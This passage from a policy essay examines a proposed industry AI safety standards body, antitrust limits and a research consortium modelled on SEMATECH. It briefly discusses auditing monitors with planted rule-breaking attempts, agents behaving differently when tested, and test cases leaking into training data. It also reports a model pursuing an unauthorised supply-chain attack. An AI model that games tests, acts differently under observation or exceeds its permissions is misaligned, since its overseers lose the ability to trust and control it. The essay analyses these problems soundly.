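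The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before it got involved, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Meta made consensus difficult. Gold (2026) writes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Meta holds that each company should answer for the safety of its own products.

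Meta did, however, sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, bring in an outside assessor, and have both report to a board committee. Meta seems to object less to making promises than to a body that could enforce them.

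In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Of the four largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all of these efforts, and the other two have each joined a different subset.

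| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards authority talks | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |

SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December 2026. Most of the coverage repeats The Information's September story, which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI publicly confirmed only the talks. The retellings differ on details. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive, while Stocktwits reported that they had only considered him.

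The White House met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on deadlines only for steps each company takes by itself. Each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's account does not mention SAFA.

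On 12 October UK AISI, a public body, published a post on technical best practice for frontier AI development, including its view of the challenges developers face. Developers may accept its advice more readily than a rival's because it doesn't compete with them. But it has no power over American companies, which can ignore the advice.

### What a standards body leaves undone

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, define what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, and support the outside organisations that test models before release. Its planners have not agreed on whether it should test models itself. According to Stocktwits, some of them want it to because they think the US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

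A research consortium finds out which methods work and tries to invent the missing ones, while a standards body chooses among existing methods and checks whether companies use them.

Suppose SAFA required developers to show that their monitoring catches at least 95 percent of an AI agent's attempts to break its rules. An auditor could plant 59 attempts and see whether the monitor catches them all. A monitor that caught only 95 percent of attempts would pass this test about one time in 20, so passing is fairly strong evidence that a monitor meets the standard. For a standard of 99 percent, the auditor would need 299 attempts.

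The result is easy to calculate but means little unless the planted attempts resemble what a real agent would do. If agents behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a developer could meet the standard and still have an unsafe system. Researchers have to study how agents actually break rules before an auditor can write a good test.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from Oxford University's AI governance researchers, found that international standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and change too slowly to keep up with it. It recommends combining their rigour with the more specific methods in developers' own safety frameworks. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company is supporting the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that an outside assessor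 can check. Better criteria would make it easier to compare developers, but they would not produce new safeguards.

SEMATECH both set standards and ran a laboratory. Its engineers ran the machines, so they knew what a test of them should measure. An AI standards authority with no laboratory would have to get that knowledge from its members, who have an interest in tests that their own models pass.

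### What antitrust law already covers

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to slow down, because they would be agreeing to give customers less. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. According to the Center for AI Safety, Amodei also wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver" to allow safety discussions.

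A lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. xAI was not reported to be in the SAFA talks, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. xAI's inclusion suggests that the plaintiffs object more to the plan to slow down than to joint standards.

Joint research carries much less antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which protected SEMATECH, applies to any industry. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If six developers registered a venture to find better ways to detect agents that break their rules, they would have the same protection as the chip makers, including from triple damages.

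The Act does not protect an agreement that restricts members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect the venture's secrets. It would not protect a promise by each developer to train its next model more slowly, so developers cannot register a safety consortium and then use it to arrange a pause. They would also need to be careful about a milder agreement to hold back a release until a joint study is finished.

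Standards are an intermediate case. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but only if they follow open procedures that balance the interests of those affected. A body set up and run by three developers might not qualify. Even if it did, the limit on damages would cover only the organisation, not the companies that write standards through it, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

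A safety standard can keep out small competitors, so courts would have a real antitrust question to consider. If the tests for each new model cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with $50 million spends 10 percent. Large developers could then support a strict standard both to improve safety and to keep out competitors, and it would be hard to tell which reason mattered more.

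The Accord may help a little. Its signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this provision could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. It would probably deter the government's own lawyers more than private parties, who can bring antitrust suits themselves under laws that a voluntary document does not change. For research alone, however, the developers probably need no waiver.

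### Six companies with the same problem

The best argument for a research consortium is that the Accord's six signatories are about to duplicate much of each other's work. Each has to set up controls that stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. AI developers disclosed throughout 2026 that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). In October, UK AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on.

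The planted attempts show how much work a consortium could save. Suppose an expert takes a week to design one realistic attempt. A developer that needs 300 of them then needs about six years of expert work. If six developers design 50 each and pool them, each gets all 300 for about one year of work. Experts who can do this are scarce, so the time saved probably matters more than the money.

Six teams working separately may each find a weakness that the others miss, although pooling preserves most of this advantage because each company still designs its own share of the test cases. A more serious risk of pooling is that the shared cases get into a model's training data, since a model trained on them can pass the test without being any safer. Members would have to keep the cases out of their training data and trust their rivals to do the same.

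The savings could also be a disadvantage. SEMATECH's members probably cut their own research somewhat once they shared the consortium's results. If AI developers did the same, they would learn as much as before for less money, but the public, which presumably wants more safety research, would get no more of it. A consortium could avoid this by choosing projects that no member would do alone, or by requiring members to maintain their own research spending.

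This kind of research might also stop being precompetitive. A developer now gains little from being the only one that understands why agents exceed their instructions. But companies that let agents handle their accounts or customer records may begin to prefer the developer whose agents cause the least trouble. That developer would then have a reason to keep its methods secret, just as a chip maker kept its heating schedule secret once the schedule raised the yield.

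### Lending staff

SEMATECH depended on engineers who worked in Austin and then took what they had learned back to their companies. AI developers could lend safety researchers in the same way, but so far they have agreed to give outside evaluators access instead. In September Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI made a similar promise soon after.

These evaluators enter a company to examine it, while SEMATECH's assignees left their companies to work with competitors' engineers. An evaluator might discover that one developer has solved a problem that another still has, but the evaluator's contract would presumably forbid passing the solution on.

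OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October shows how sensitive such contacts are. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, a consortium would need written rules on what lent staff may discuss, because researchers who fear for their jobs will not tell competitors' staff much, even when their employer would have allowed it.

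A two-year posting would also be too long. David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". A researcher who left for two years would return to systems very unlike the ones they knew. Postings of a few months would fit better, provided the consortium chose questions that will still matter after the next model is released, such as how to judge whether a test is realistic, rather than how to stop a particular jailbreak.

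### How results would reach rival developers

Chip makers got many of SEMATECH's results by buying improved machines. A supplier improved an etching machine once and sold it to everyone. Chip makers also used the agreement on 300 mm wafers to tell suppliers what to build. AI developers buy chips and data-centre space from other companies, but they largely work out their own training methods, and no supplier sells all of them a finished safeguard.

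Nvidia, which signed the Accord, is the closest to such a supplier. It could build better protection against model theft into its chips. But a method for training a model not to deceive its users can't be built into a chip, and Google also designs its own chips.

Outside evaluators are a better way to share some results. Small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce examine models for signs of dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking their help. An evaluator that improves a test at one developer can use it at the next, much as an equipment supplier could. Most of these groups are non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Nobody has settled who will pay for the groups' new duties.

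SEMATECH faced a similar weakness in its suppliers and spent about half of its budget on external work. An AI consortium could likewise pay evaluators from a common fund, which would also mean they no longer depended on income from the companies they examined.

Free software is another way to share safety work. UK AISI has spent two years building a system for evaluating frontier models, including a tool called Inspect, and has released much of the code. Its guide explains how organisations can use single components without the whole system. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, as SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model did for machines, and developers can run it on models they keep private.

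Evaluators and software mostly spread ways of measuring a model. Methods for changing how a model behaves are harder to transfer, because each developer has to fit them into its own training process and check what else they affect. But the best-known safety method of this kind spread without a supplier.

In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, two competitors, jointly published a method for training a system on human preferences. People compare two of the system's responses and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the system to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The researchers were partly motivated by safety, since people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to define it exactly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT in 2022, and other leading developers adopted it or a similar one.

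The method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, went from paper to product in about five years, half the time SRC reported for its discoveries. The developers already had large research teams that could understand and reproduce published methods, so the lack of a common supplier did not hold them back. Paul Christiano, who led that work, is now reportedly among the candidates for scientific adviser to SAFA.

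### When a safety method improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is only a partly encouraging example. Developers adopted it because it made their chatbots much more useful, and customers paid for that. Developers would not have the same reason to adopt a method that made a model safer but no more attractive to customers.

Developers cannot always separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. Some critics of the labs think training models on human feedback, for example, sped up the race to build stronger systems. Even if it was good for safety overall, it shows that a consortium could produce results that its members value mainly for commercial reasons.

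Members would then face a problem that may have affected Japan's consortia, where firms seem to have kept some discoveries to themselves. A developer whose researcher finds a better way to use human feedback could share it with five competitors or keep it to improve its own next model. The basic method is public, but developers rarely publish the details that make it work well, such as the instructions they give the people who compare responses. The public method is like SEMATECH's single manufacturing steps, and the unpublished details are like the complete process, which AT&T would not release.

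Some safety results reveal a company's competitive position even if they don't improve any model. To show that a monitor works on its newest model, a developer has to let others see what the model tried to do, which shows competitors how capable it is. A consortium could limit this by testing on older models or on models that anyone can download. It would then have to find out whether the results hold for the newest models, which only their developers can check.

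These difficulties are smallest for testing methods and largest for training methods. A developer can share a good test of whether an agent breaks rules without revealing how it built the agent. For the same reason, SEMATECH's members agreed far more easily on how to evaluate machines than on a common recipe for making chips.

### When a safeguard costs customers

Chip makers wanted what SEMATECH produced because better machines saved them money. But some AI safeguards make a product slower or more expensive, so a developer may do better by leaving them out.

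Suppose two competing AI developers can each monitor everything their agents do. Monitoring costs each developer $20 million a year and slows its agents down. If only one developer monitors, it loses customers worth $60 million a year to the other. Each developer that doesn't monitor causes accidents that cost both companies an average of $15 million a year each, because customers and governments blame the whole industry. If neither monitors, each loses $30 million a year to accidents, so both would be better off if both paid $20 million for monitoring. But a developer that monitors alone pays $20 million and loses $60 million in sales to avoid $15 million of damage.

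The table adds two improved versions of the monitor. The last column is the same whether or not the rival has already adopted it.

| Monitor | Running cost ($m) | Sales lost if the rival has none ($m) | Gain to each if both adopt ($m) | Gain from a developer's own decision to adopt ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 20 | 60 | 10 | −65 |
| Faster version | 10 | 20 | 20 | −15 |
| Cheap and fast version | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

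Research can solve the problem completely if it leads to the third monitor, because each developer will then adopt it without being asked. This is the strongest reason to fund joint work on cheaper safeguards. The second monitor is better than the first, but each developer still gains by skipping it, so a standard with penalties or a law would have to follow the research.

Work on filtering suggests that research can sometimes find safeguards that take little away from a model's usefulness. UK AISI tested whether developers of protein models that anyone can download and adapt can prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, so it presumably left most of a model's legitimate abilities intact, but its effect may not last if someone trains the model further. The finding covers only one kind of model, and a developer that does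 not filter can still give everyone the ability that others removed.

Developers have so far mostly adopted measures that demand little of them. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 had not. The twelve include Meta, xAI and Nvidia as well as the members of the SAFA talks, so the idea has spread across the industry's main divisions. Every policy that METR studied in 2024 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a policy takes little effort to write, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The policies show that rivals can agree on wording and a general approach, but they are poor evidence that all of them would accept a monitor that drove customers away.

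Outside evaluators are a harder test because they see a company's secrets. Two developers promised them close access within days of each other in September, after public alarm about AI had grown. In October CNBC found that the evaluators' funding, their access and whom they would report to were still unsettled, and that OpenAI was still finalising contracts. In December all six signatories of the Accord agreed to hire an auditor by the end of that month, so by January it should be clear which of them did. Political pressure seems to have moved the companies faster than research did, although its influence can also fade sooner.

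The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that mislead consumers, could punish a signatory that broke its published commitments. But the FTC can act only on what a company promised, so vague promises protect the company. Cato favours letting developers choose their own auditors, because this avoids a slow system of government licences. A developer could then choose a lenient auditor, unless a body such as SAFA sets the auditors' qualifications. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

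SAFA would have the same difficulty with companies that stay outside it. Stockbrokers cannot avoid FINRA's rules by staying out, because the law requires them to join. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all adopted the slower monitor under a SAFA standard and Meta did not, some of their customers could move to Meta. The three would then have to choose between losing sales and loosening the standard. A consortium that had developed the monitor could help them only by making it cheaper to run.
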